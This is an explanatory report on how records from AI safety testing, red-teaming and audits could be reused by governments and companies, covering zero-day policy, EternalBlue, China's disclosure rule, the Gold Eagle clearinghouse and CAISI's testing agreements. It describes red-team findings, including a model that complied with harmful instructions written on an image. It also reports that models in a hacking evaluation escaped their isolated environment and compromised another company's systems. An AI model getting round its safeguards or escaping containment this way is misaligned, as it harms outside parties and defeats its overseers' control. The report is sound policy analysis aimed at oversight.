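# How Data from AI Safety Testing and Audits Can Be Repurposed by Governments and Firms

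## What AI testing produces and who holds it

AI safety testing means checking AI systems for abilities or flaws that could cause harm. Most of it concerns general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, which can write working software, explain laboratory procedures and carry out long tasks with little supervision. The companies that develop these models test them before release, and outside organisations, both private and governmental, also test them. The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models.

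To find out whether an AI model can break into a computer network, an evaluator has to let it try, and then has a record of any break-ins that work. Testers collect such material to make systems safer, but much of it would also help someone attack a network, build a weapon, pressure a company or get ahead of a competitor. Some of the people who could use it in these ways hold it legitimately.

### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

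An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any systematic assessment of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after release. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions on which the model is scored.

Dangerous abilities are harder to measure, because a high test score may make no practical difference to what anyone can do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the problem using a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. The ladder is the skill, money, equipment and access they already have, and the evaluator tries to find out how many rungs the model adds. The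 paper cites one study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a 153-participant laboratory trial in which models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the physical work.

Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find how it fails. OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's standing red team. In one operation, the team found that a model that usually refused harmful requests in plain text would often comply when the same instructions were written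 on an image. A benchmark would probably have missed this, since benchmarks measure harms that are already defined.

In an audit, someone other than the developer checks a system, a company's practices or its claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for a demanding version, in which outside experts with deep access to non-public information verify a company's safety and security claims and measure its practices against standards. The paper compares this to how companies already open their files to financial auditors. Audits, evaluations and red-teaming overlap a good deal in practice. An outside firm may red-team a model as one part of an evaluation, and an auditor may rely on the result.

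### Seven kinds of record

Testing produces seven kinds of record, counting access to the model itself. Access is not a document, but a holder can share or misuse it in much the same way. The second uses in the table are things a holder could do, whether or not anyone has done them.

| Record | Protective use | Possible second use | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability scores | Deciding whether and how to release a model | Picking the best model for an attack; pressing a company or a rival state | Developer and evaluator; the public gets a summary |
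| Transcripts of dangerous output | Checking that a score is right | Instructions for an intrusion or a weapon | Evaluator, and the developer if the test ran on its servers |
| Attack records | Repairing safeguards; testing later models | Getting past the safeguards of models still in service | Red team and the developer's product teams |
| Software flaws | Patching the software | Breaking into computers that run it | Whoever ran the test, then the software's maker |
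| Access to the model, including safeguard-reduced versions | Measuring the model's full ability | Running real operations; copying the model | Evaluator, for as long as the developer allows |
| Company secrets | Verifying the company's claims | Helping a competitor | Auditor, the company's board, sometimes a regulator |
| Records about testers and users | Judging whether a result is sound; tracing misuse | Policing, profiling, persuasion | Evaluator and developer |

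Scores are the most public of the seven. Developers summarise them in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish two sets of scores, one for what the model can do with its safeguards off and one for how well the safeguards hold. In its demonstration on models of that period, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70 to 75% on a test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons. When FAR.AI turned the questions into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. From those figures, a regulator would conclude that GPT-4o needed better safeguards, and someone who wanted help with a chemical weapon would conclude that it was the model to ask.

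Transcripts contain details that a score only summarizes. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that full transcripts may expose information about specific pathogens or weak points in safeguards. It is hard to judge from the transcript alone how much harm this could do. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, without establishing whether a user could act on it.

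An attack record is the set of prompts, code and transcripts that made a system fail in a test, so it contains the method as well as the result. Microsoft's red team records the kind of person it is imitating, the technique, the steps to reproduce the attack, the weakness and the impact. The steps have to be exact because the product teams that make the repairs need to see the failure for themselves, but the same detail would let anyone else repeat the attack. Teams also have good reason to keep old attacks. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia and Oguine, 2026), which draws on interviews with 22 practitioners who design and assess red-team datasets, treats these datasets as critical because they determine the scope and accuracy of later evaluations.

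AI testing can uncover software flaws as a by-product. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability. Security researchers call this a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet patched. The maker usually has no part in the test. Even in projects meant for defence, AI systems can find more flaws than they patch. In a contest for AI systems held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, the entrants found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches.

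Evaluators can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access they can only send requests and read answers, while deeper levels let them see the model's internal calculations or retrain it. Even black-box access can be powerful, because it may include a safeguard-reduced model, a version with its refusals weakened or removed so that testers can measure its full ability. CAISI says that developers frequently provide it with such versions. Charnock and colleagues accept that, in an extreme case, a malicious evaluator could use one to help with a cyberattack. The developer can end access, unlike the other kinds of record, provided the model has stayed on the developer's own servers.

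A company cannot take back a secret once an auditor has read it. Charnock and colleagues mention secrets such as the make-up of the training data, the settings of safety filters and the software built around a model. Brundage and colleagues add allocations of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. Brundage and colleagues see a benefit in an auditor working with several companies, because the auditor can spot patterns and spread good practice. Charnock and colleagues worry that such an auditor may unintentionally carry one company's know-how to another. Both are right, and a contract that tried to prevent this transfer would probably also reduce the benefit.

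AI testing and the security measures around it both produce records about people. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) recommends red-teaming and field testing because they yield data on how people use AI systems, both normally and with hostile intent. For security, Charnock and colleagues recommend screening personnel and keeping audit trails that show who connected to a server and which files they opened. A developer that follows this advice will protect its secrets better, but it will also hold detailed records on its testers.

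### One test, from request to archive

In a hypothetical case, a developer has finished a new model and wants to know how well it can hack before releasing it. The developer and a private evaluator sign a contract that sets the scope and dates of the testing and includes a non-disclosure clause. The evaluator sends the developer the names of five staff for screening, so the developer has records about the testers before testing begins.

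The developer then gives the evaluator accounts on its servers for two versions of the model, the one the public will get and one with the refusals removed. It also sends the system prompt (the standing instructions that shape the model's behaviour), a list of the tools the model can use and the results of its own hacking tests. The evaluator now has copies of this confidential material on its machines. The accounts will close after twenty working days, the minimum that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests for most evaluations. Real evaluators often get less time. Charnock and colleagues note that those who tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had a week at most.

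Over the next weeks, the evaluator tests the model on 40 practice networks. The safeguard-reduced version breaks into 26, while the public version usually refuses and breaks into four. Every attempt leaves a transcript containing the attack code, and the developer's server logs hold the same text. Two red-teamers then work on the public version until they find a way of asking that it does not refuse, and they write up the steps. The developer's safeguards team receives the write-up, and the evaluator keeps a copy to try on the next model.

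On the thirty-first network, the model unexpectedly gets in through a previously unreported flaw in a real file-transfer program, which the evaluator had installed to make the exercise lifelike. The program's maker has signed no agreement and does not know about the test. The evaluator tells the maker and the model's developer about the flaw and describes it in its full report. Finally, it recruits 30 volunteers with little experience to attempt the same exercise, half with the model's help. Its files now include the volunteers' names, their skill tests and everything they typed.

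The reporting follows the pattern Brundage and colleagues propose. The full report goes to the developer's board and executives and, in this case, to a government testing institute, while the public reads a summary. The accounts close and the files go into storage. The developer has almost everything, including the volunteers' prompts in its logs. The evaluator has the secrets, the transcripts, the attack record and the volunteers' personal details. The institute has the scores and a description of the flaw. Four organisations knew about the flaw before a patch existed, but the people who run the file-transfer program, whom an attacker would reach through it, did not.

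In practice, outsiders can end up with much less. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only external investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Investigators working on those terms take away little that they could misuse, but they also cannot check much, which is Goyal and colleagues' objection. The paper's experiments suggest some room for negotiation, because the most useful kind of access depended on the question. More queries and computing power helped an auditor more than a deeper look inside the model when estimating how unequally it treats two groups, but the deeper look was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped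 in false answers.

### Repurposing

Repurposing means using information for a purpose other than the one it was collected or disclosed for. It can happen without a leak or theft. The evaluator in the invented case could use the file-transfer flaw in paid break-in work without any file leaving its office. Its non-disclosure promise would not cover this, because it limits only whom the evaluator may tell. That would take a use restriction, which limits what the evaluator itself may do with the information.

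In other cases, the people who supplied the information agree to a second use, on known terms, before it begins. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, provides for a worldwide network of monitoring stations so that governments can detect one another's nuclear tests. The network's seismic stations and underwater microphones also pick up undersea earthquakes. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which killed more than 200,000 people, the treaty organisation's member states agreed to send station data straight to tsunami warning centres, first as a trial and later under standing agreements. Governments gave up very little by sharing the data, and people on exposed coasts stood to gain warning time.

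Whether a reuse does harm depends on who holds the record, what it enables, what binds the holder and who bears the loss.

A test record is more useful to a holder who already has most of the knowledge and equipment needed to act on it. CSIS observes that an explanation of uranium enrichment gives a hobbyist nothing to build with, but a state with scientists and facilities might find in it the one piece it lacked. Records can also reach more holders within a government. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* (2026) reports that CAISI sees models from five developers before the public does, and CAISI says that evaluators from across government may take part in its tests. Governments can also order developers to share their results. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers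 of models that posed serious national risks to share the results of all their red-team safety tests. The order is no longer in force.

Some test records stay useful longer than others. A record of an attack on a model's safeguards loses most of its value once the developer repairs them, and a record of a software flaw loses its value gradually as people install the patch on their machines. A sound protocol for making a pathogen does not go out of date in this way, so how long someone keeps a transcript can matter as much as who keeps it.

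Outsiders often cannot find out what terms bind the holder of testing data. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Governments can be just as secretive. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration later declined to produce key documents about it, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them. The unpublished terms may still bind the agencies effectively, but users of the models cannot know whether they do, although participating developers may.

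Repurposing test data often harms people who were never party to the arrangement. If an auditor's knowledge of one company's methods reaches a rival, the injured company signed a contract and can sue or refuse the next audit. The volunteers in the invented case have less recourse, and the people who run the file-transfer program have none. Repurposing can also weaken testing itself, because staff who expect their findings to count against them have a reason to write down less. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) cites a warning from the writers Wood and Duggan that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may hear less about possible vulnerabilities.

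## Software flaws reported for defence and used for attack

Records of software flaws have been reused for longer than any other testing records. US agencies were breaking into computers through unreported flaws by the 1990s, long before AI models could find any. A flaw report names the product and affected versions, describes the steps that trigger the fault and often includes a short program to prove it. The maker needs all of this to repair the software. An attacker who reads the same report can skip the search for a way in, which is usually the slow part of an attack, and can keep using the flaw against any machine whose owner has not installed the patch.

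### The life of a zero-day

In the hypothetical test, the model gets into a practice network through an unreported flaw in a file-transfer program. At first, only the evaluator and the model's developer know the method, and either could report, use or sell it. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, an article in Columbia University's *Journal of International Affairs*, describes grey-market brokers who connect people who find flaws with software makers that want to patch them or attackers who want to exploit them. If an employee of the evaluator sells the method to an attacker, the program's maker may not learn of the flaw for years.

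The evaluator can report the flaw directly to the maker or through a coordinator, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this work in the United States since 1988. Either way, the report reaches more people and is stored in more databases. A thief can take it from one of those databases, and in some countries the government can demand a copy.

The maker then writes a patch. Before releasing it, the maker may warn security companies so that their products can detect attacks from the first day. Any of those companies could leak the flaw.

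Releasing the patch ends the secrecy, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program and work out what the maker changed. Specialists then call the flaw an n-day, meaning that it has been public for some number of days. Many machines remain vulnerable because administrators have to test a patch before they trust it. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, recalls the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports around the world in 2024.

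Attackers have already used a flaw that an AI system found for defensive purposes. A research agent built by the security company Hacktron discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that let an outsider run commands without logging in. Nobody had to leak it, because it was disclosed publicly. One group was exploiting it within four days of the disclosure and five more within seven, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), which draws on Google's threat analysts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) notes that Google's analysts treat the case as an early indicator rather than a trend.

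Attackers exploited about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. But they exploited 141 flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, and zero-days account for less than half of the monthly increase. Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI tools to turn patches and disclosure notices into working attacks. Defenders already had little time. In March the security firm Mandiant said that patches were arriving an average of seven days after exploits, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

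### How the US government decides whether to keep a flaw

A US agency that finds a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, can tell the maker or keep the flaw for its own break-ins. Since 2010, government policy has required agencies to review that choice together through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (an "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome). According to the journalist Zetter's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the process stayed secret until 2014, when it was revealed after Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used encryption software. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied the report and cited the process as evidence of the government's good faith. The office left out that agencies had largely ignored the process until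 2013. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zetter that only the NSA was reviewing flaws in those years, and that it did so internally.

The U.S. government's public charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), covers civilian, military and contract staff across the government. Under that wording, a zero-day that CAISI's own testers found while evaluating an AI model would have to go through the process. A flaw that a private evaluator had already reported to the software's maker would be exempt, because the charter treats a flaw as publicly known once the maker knows about it.

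The Equities Review Board has members from ten government bodies and none from outside the government. The ten are the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The Defense Department's representation includes Cyber Command and the parts of the NSA that protect systems and spy on them. A National Security Council official directs the process. The NSA also serves as its secretariat and keeps the records, and the charter requires it to be neutral in that role.

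An agency sends the secretariat a description of the flaw and a recommendation to disclose or restrict it. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five business days to claim a stake and say whether they agree with the recommendation, and seven more to settle any disagreement with the agency that found the flaw. If they cannot settle it, the board votes. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council, and disclosure waits until the appeal is over. If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw tells the maker, within seven business days when possible. The board reconsiders every restricted flaw once a year. If an agency sees someone else exploiting one of these flaws, the discussion reopens by the next business day.

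The board can also choose something in between, such as telling certain organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, or limiting how agencies may use it.

The published criteria begin with defensive questions about how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether a patch would be released and installed. The board weighs the answers against the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations and police work, and considers whether another method would serve as well. It also considers the harm to relations with industry and foreign governments if the secret came out. The question about patching can favour secrecy, since the board must ask whether enough users would install a patch to make up for what attackers learn from it. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist who runs the firm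 Luta Security, told Zetter that there is no reliable formula for such judgements. Even Microsoft struggles to tell how many resellers have built a vulnerable piece of code into medical devices or bank machines.

The charter exempts flaws from the board's review if partner agreements or sensitive operations restrict them, and lists the exact categories in a classified annex. According to Zetter, the exemptions cover flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement, which a seller will want if it plans to sell the same flaw again, and flaws that foreign governments share under similar terms. Agencies still have to report exempt flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members how many they have. The charter also excludes flaws from security researchers and incident response if they are meant to be disclosed quickly.

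When Zetter wrote in early 2025, the only public official count was a one-page document, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023. Twenty-nine were new, and the board had previously voted to keep the other ten secret. The page gives no figure for flaws withheld. It also omits the number that makers went on to patch, which the law requires it to include, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that number.

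Officials have said that more than 90% of the flaws reviewed end in disclosure. If that held for the 29 new ones, the board kept about three that year, but outsiders cannot check this, and the figure would not include exempt flaws. Flaws can also stay useful for a long time. Zetter cites a 2017 RAND study in which one set of zero-days, made available to the government by a private seller, generally survived for seven years or more.

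Congress wrote only the reporting duty into law, so an administration can change the rest as long as it notifies the intelligence committees. Jason Healey of Columbia University told Zetter he could easily imagine the default shifting from disclosing a flaw to keeping it secret.

### EternalBlue

The NSA lost control of one of its secret flaws in 2016. That August, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put up for sale a collection of hacking tools that security researchers linked to the agency. eWeek's *Should Leaked Exploits Be Revealed by the NSA?* put the asking price at 1 million bitcoin, then about $580 million, and reported a suspected link between the sellers and Russia. One of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files over a network, and let an attacker run code on a remote machine without a password.

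Microsoft patched the flaw on March 14, 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit for it, a month later. WannaCry, released on May 12, used the exploit to spread between computers, encrypting files and demanding payment. It reached more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries within days. Britain's National Audit Office later found that it had disrupted at least a third of England's NHS trusts, which run public hospitals. The US and British governments blamed North Korea. NotPetya, which began in Ukraine in June, used the same exploit to spread. The Century Foundation, a US think tank, describes it as even more prolific.

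The leak, the patch and the attacks are documented, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said publicly that the code came from the NSA. It is less certain how long the agency kept the flaw secret. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2017, citing unnamed former officials, that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and had warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft. If so, the agency had the flaw by early 2012, when, by Daniel's account, it was still doing its own reviews of the flaws it found.

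Most of the infected machines ran a version of Windows for which the patch had been available for two months, so the agency's secrecy was only part of the cause. Their owners would have had years to install the patch if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it. However, former officials told the *Post* that the tool had brought in exceptional intelligence, and the charter argues that exploiting a flaw is sometimes the only way to discover a serious intrusion. Those gains remain classified, so the public cannot weigh them against the damage to the hospitals.

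### China's 48-hour rule

The US board decides about flaws that the government already has. A Chinese regulation in force since September 1, 2021 requires companies to tell the government about flaws they find or receive reports of. Makers of network products must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of it, in most cases before a patch can be ready. The regulation also encourages independent researchers to report to the ministry, and forbids them to give details of an undisclosed flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

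*Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traces what happens to software flaws reported to China's industry ministry. The ministry's database passes the reports to CNCERT/CC, the national computer emergency team, which shares them with partner organisations. The study found that these partners included the Beijing bureau of the Ministry of State Security, which runs many of China's foreign hacking operations. They also included the security company Topsec and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, both of which have worked with the Chinese military's hackers.

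Their evidence comes from regulations, official web pages and membership lists. It documents the route but does not show a particular flaw passing along it and into an attack. Microsoft went further in its *Digital Defense Report* for 2022, saying that a rise in zero-day use by China-based groups was likely due to the rule's first full year. The rise could have other causes, including better detection.

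The effect on what Chinese researchers report abroad is hard to measure. They may still tell a foreign maker about a flaw in its product, so the number of such reports could hold steady while the Chinese state collected a copy of each one. A fall in reports would not prove that the state was hoarding flaws, because researchers might have become cautious, as they have had reason to. In November 2021 a researcher at Alibaba's cloud business reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a logging tool used across the internet, to the foundation that maintains the tool. Chinese media reported the next month that the industry ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not told the ministry promptly.

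### Microsoft's early warnings and the SharePoint attacks

Companies also share flaws voluntarily, which can give attackers a way to learn of them. Since 2008 the Microsoft Active Protections Program has given selected security vendors details of flaws shortly before the patches come out, so that their products can block attacks on the day of release. In 2012 Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaking the program's non-disclosure agreement, after attack code for a flaw in Windows' remote-desktop feature appeared online.

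SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, is a weaker case. A Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a way into SharePoint servers at a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, and the organiser, the Zero Day Initiative, passed the details to Microsoft. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative said that Microsoft notified programme members on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Microsoft dated the first exploitation attempts to July 7, the day before it released its patches. The patches were incomplete, and attackers went on to compromise hundreds of organisations. Microsoft attributed attacks to three groups based in China, two of which it described as state-backed.

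Bloomberg reported later that month, citing unnamed people, that Microsoft was investigating whether the programme had leaked. In August Microsoft stopped giving sample attack code to members in countries that require firms to report flaws to the government, including China. The attacks and the restriction are proved, but nobody has publicly proved that a member passed the flaw on. The timing fits a leak, but attackers could also have found the flaw themselves or learned of it from someone else who had seen the contest entry.

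### Flaws found by the thousand

All of these arrangements date from a time when flaws were scarce and took skill to find. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software before attackers had anything as capable. By May 22 the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June.

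The ten thousand figure is the company's own. The security expert Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objects that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic refuses to release details. He also disputes that Mythos is better at this work than other models. Publishing a list of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but Anthropic could still publish totals by stage and let an outside auditor check a sample.

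Anthropic also scans open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, the company had reported 1,596 flaws of all severities to 281 projects by May 22, and 97 of them, about 6%, were confirmed patched. The alliance also divides the 97 by the ten thousand flaws attributed to the partners, which understates the share patched because Anthropic found the open-source flaws separately. An article reposted on longform.social gives an estimate of about 3,900 serious open-source flaws, of which Anthropic had reported 530 and maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed time to write patches.

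On those estimates, maintainers had heard about roughly one in seven of the serious flaws. Anthropic had a fair reason to hold back the rest, because a maintainer with no time to write a patch gains little from another report. The backlog still leaves the company holding many working ways into widely used software. Even if it used none of them, it would have to guard them all against thieves and any government that asked for a copy.

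### The clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409

The US government now collects such findings too. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), was signed by President Trump on June 2. Section 2(d) directs the Treasury Secretary to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that choose to take part. The clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning for software flaws, discover and validate them, and coordinate and prioritise repairs and the distribution of patches. The Treasury Secretary must consult the National Cyber Director, the Secretary of War (as the Defense Secretary is now called), acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, which defends civilian networks.

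Section 2(d) neither permits nor forbids agencies to withhold flaws. Its instruction to coordinate repairs suggests disclosure, but the order leaves every department's existing legal authority intact, including the NSA's authority to spy, and gives outsiders no right to enforce the order. Section 3, one page later, covers government access to unreleased AI models and calls for "use" and "nondisclosure" requirements to protect the developer. Section 2(d) has no such wording to protect the finder of a flaw or the people who run the software.

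If the 2017 charter still applies, it appears to exclude flaws that researchers send to the clearinghouse for quick disclosure, so no board would vote on whether to withhold them. That helps the researcher if the report goes straight to the software's maker. If the report stalls, however, the flaw would also miss the annual review that withheld flaws get. Flaws that the clearinghouse finds through its own scanning are ordinary government discoveries, so the board could vote to withhold them.

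The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14. It sits in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Officials said that industry and government engineers would rank and fix the flaws, but they would not name the participating companies, according to CNN's Gold (2026) in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. They also had not specified which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

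Two weeks later, the law firm K&L Gates, in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), found no published guidance on confidentiality or on how the clearinghouse would set priorities. The firm advised companies to consider, before sharing anything, whether regulators might use what they sent. Companies' main legal protections for sharing such information, under a 2015 law, were due to expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed them. On August 14, CISA published a fact sheet describing software to take in and validate AI-generated reports and remove duplicates. Four days later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the government had still said very little about how the programme would work.

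K&L Gates describes Gold Eagle as a platform that collects reports and sends selected ones to VINCE, the system through which the CERT Coordination Center works with software makers. It is unclear what happens to the rest. In Mondaq's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative For Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, lawyers at Mayer Brown ask whether the programme will share all its findings in the same way and how long they will stay among its members. The CERT Coordination Center belongs to a research institute that Carnegie Mellon runs and the Department of War sponsors. K&L Gates regards such institutes as trustworthy custodians because the rules require them to be independent and bar them from most competition with industry, but it also notes that they must fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor. The NSA is part of the same department, so submitted flaws could reach its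 hackers this way, though no public evidence suggests that any have.

Theft is a more familiar danger. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target", because one break-in could yield flaws that a thief would otherwise have to attack more than a thousand projects and companies to get. She also doubts that the center has enough analysts. Without them, reports could wait for weeks or months, giving thieves and insiders more time to copy them. She does see value in a clearinghouse that checks reports before they reach overworked maintainers and tells everyone affected about the fix. Alex Stamos, of the security firm Corridor, sees no need for the clearinghouse and would rather restore CISA's staff and its old partnerships.

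Of the agencies involved, CISA is the one whose main job is defence, so its role matters. It says it helps run Gold Eagle, but Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported on October 5 that CISA was absent from the government's latest AI security project.

Daniel and Healey have since argued together, in *After the Flood* (September 2026), that the equities process must change because AI will find so many more flaws, including ones the government would keep for hacking. Recent figures support their argument. The board meets once a month, and the process led to 39 disclosures in a year, while Glasswing's partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in less than two months. A clearinghouse working at anything like that rate could not ask ten agencies to review each flaw it found. It would need a general rule, and the simplest would require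 it to tell the maker about every flaw it confirms and bar agencies from using the flaw in the meantime.

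## Model access given for testing and used for operations

A software flaw gives a hacking unit a way into one product. The AI model that found the flaw can look for others, so the unit would rather have the model than a list of its findings. During 2026 the US government arranged to examine the strongest American models before their public release, largely to find out how well they could break into computers. The NSA, whose job includes breaking into foreign computers, has a leading role in those arrangements.

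### One score, two readers

Evaluators measure how well a model can hack by giving it practice targets and counting how many it breaks into. A high count that makes a regulator cautious also makes the model attractive to a hacking unit. In the hypothetical test, the model broke into 26 of 40 practice networks with its refusals removed and four with them in place. The regulator would start with the four, which show what an ordinary customer might manage, and use the 26 to judge how much depends on the safeguards. The hacking unit would ignore the four and look in the evaluator's files for which networks the model failed to break into, how long each break-in took and what the computing cost. The files would contain all of that.

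The score is still an imperfect guide for an attacker. Practice networks often have nobody monitoring them, whereas an intelligence agency usually needs to stay unnoticed for months, so a model could do well on the test and still be too easy to detect. But regulators also want realistic tests, and including alert defenders would make the results more useful to both regulators and attackers.

Keeping the test results secret denies them to criminals and foreign governments, but it does not stop an agency that runs both the tests and the operations from using the results itself.

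### What access adds to a score

A model on its own only produces text. To test how well it can hack, evaluators write software that runs its commands, returns the results and lets it try again, and they refine their instructions until it performs as well as it can. They have to do this well because a poor set-up could make a dangerous model look safe, and by the end they have built a working attack system.

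After weeks of practice, they also know which jobs the model does reliably, where it goes wrong and how closely someone has to supervise it. When the developer closes the accounts, the agency loses access to the model but keeps the software, the instructions and the staff who know how to use them. It can then use all of these with a model it has bought.

A safeguard-reduced version of a model is harder to get without testing access. An agency would have to defeat the public model's safeguards or persuade the developer to sell it a different version.

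It also matters where the model runs. If it runs on the developer's own servers, the logs would record any attempt to use it against a real target, and the developer could cut off access. In a classified facility, the developer's staff would probably see nothing. There is a good reason to test there, because questions about weapons or government networks may themselves be secret, but doing so keeps out the developer, who is best placed to notice if the model is also used for operations.

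No public evidence shows that an agency has used a model supplied for testing in an operation. Agencies can get models openly. In the spring of 2026 the Pentagon agreed with seven AI companies to put their models on its classified networks, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. An agency with a contract like that has less reason to misuse access given for testing. It would have more reason if the company refused to sell the model for that purpose, or if the model was not yet on sale.

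### CAISI's agreements with five developers

The first formal arrangements date from August 2024, when CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers.

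The agreements cover evaluation before and after release, and joint research. According to CAISI, they are also meant to give the government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". A Commerce Department official who used the results to compare American and Chinese models would be using them for a stated purpose, so the developers could not call that repurposing. It is less clear whether a hacking unit's use of the results would also fit a stated purpose. Another stated aim is to understand what models can do, which an official could interpret very broadly.

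Several parts of the arrangement spread knowledge beyond the centre. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Visiting evaluators from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of specialists that the centre convenes. The NSA was among its first members in November 2024. Microsoft said it would develop shared datasets and testing workflows with government scientists, so some of the tools will remain after any one test ends.

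CAISI's announcement includes no limit on what visiting evaluators may do with this knowledge after they return to their own agencies. The agreements may contain one, but CAISI has not published them.

The centre needs its visiting intelligence staff. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) that the centre lacks the people, technical staff and computing power of the big technology companies. A rule that kept intelligence staff out would leave it with fewer people who have carried out real intrusions.

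### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Four weeks later, on June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that put the NSA in charge of the decisions about hacking. An early draft would have made pre-release vetting compulsory, and the draft Trump abandoned in May would have given the government 90 days of access to each model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes the signed version as trimmed, voluntary and limited to 30 days.

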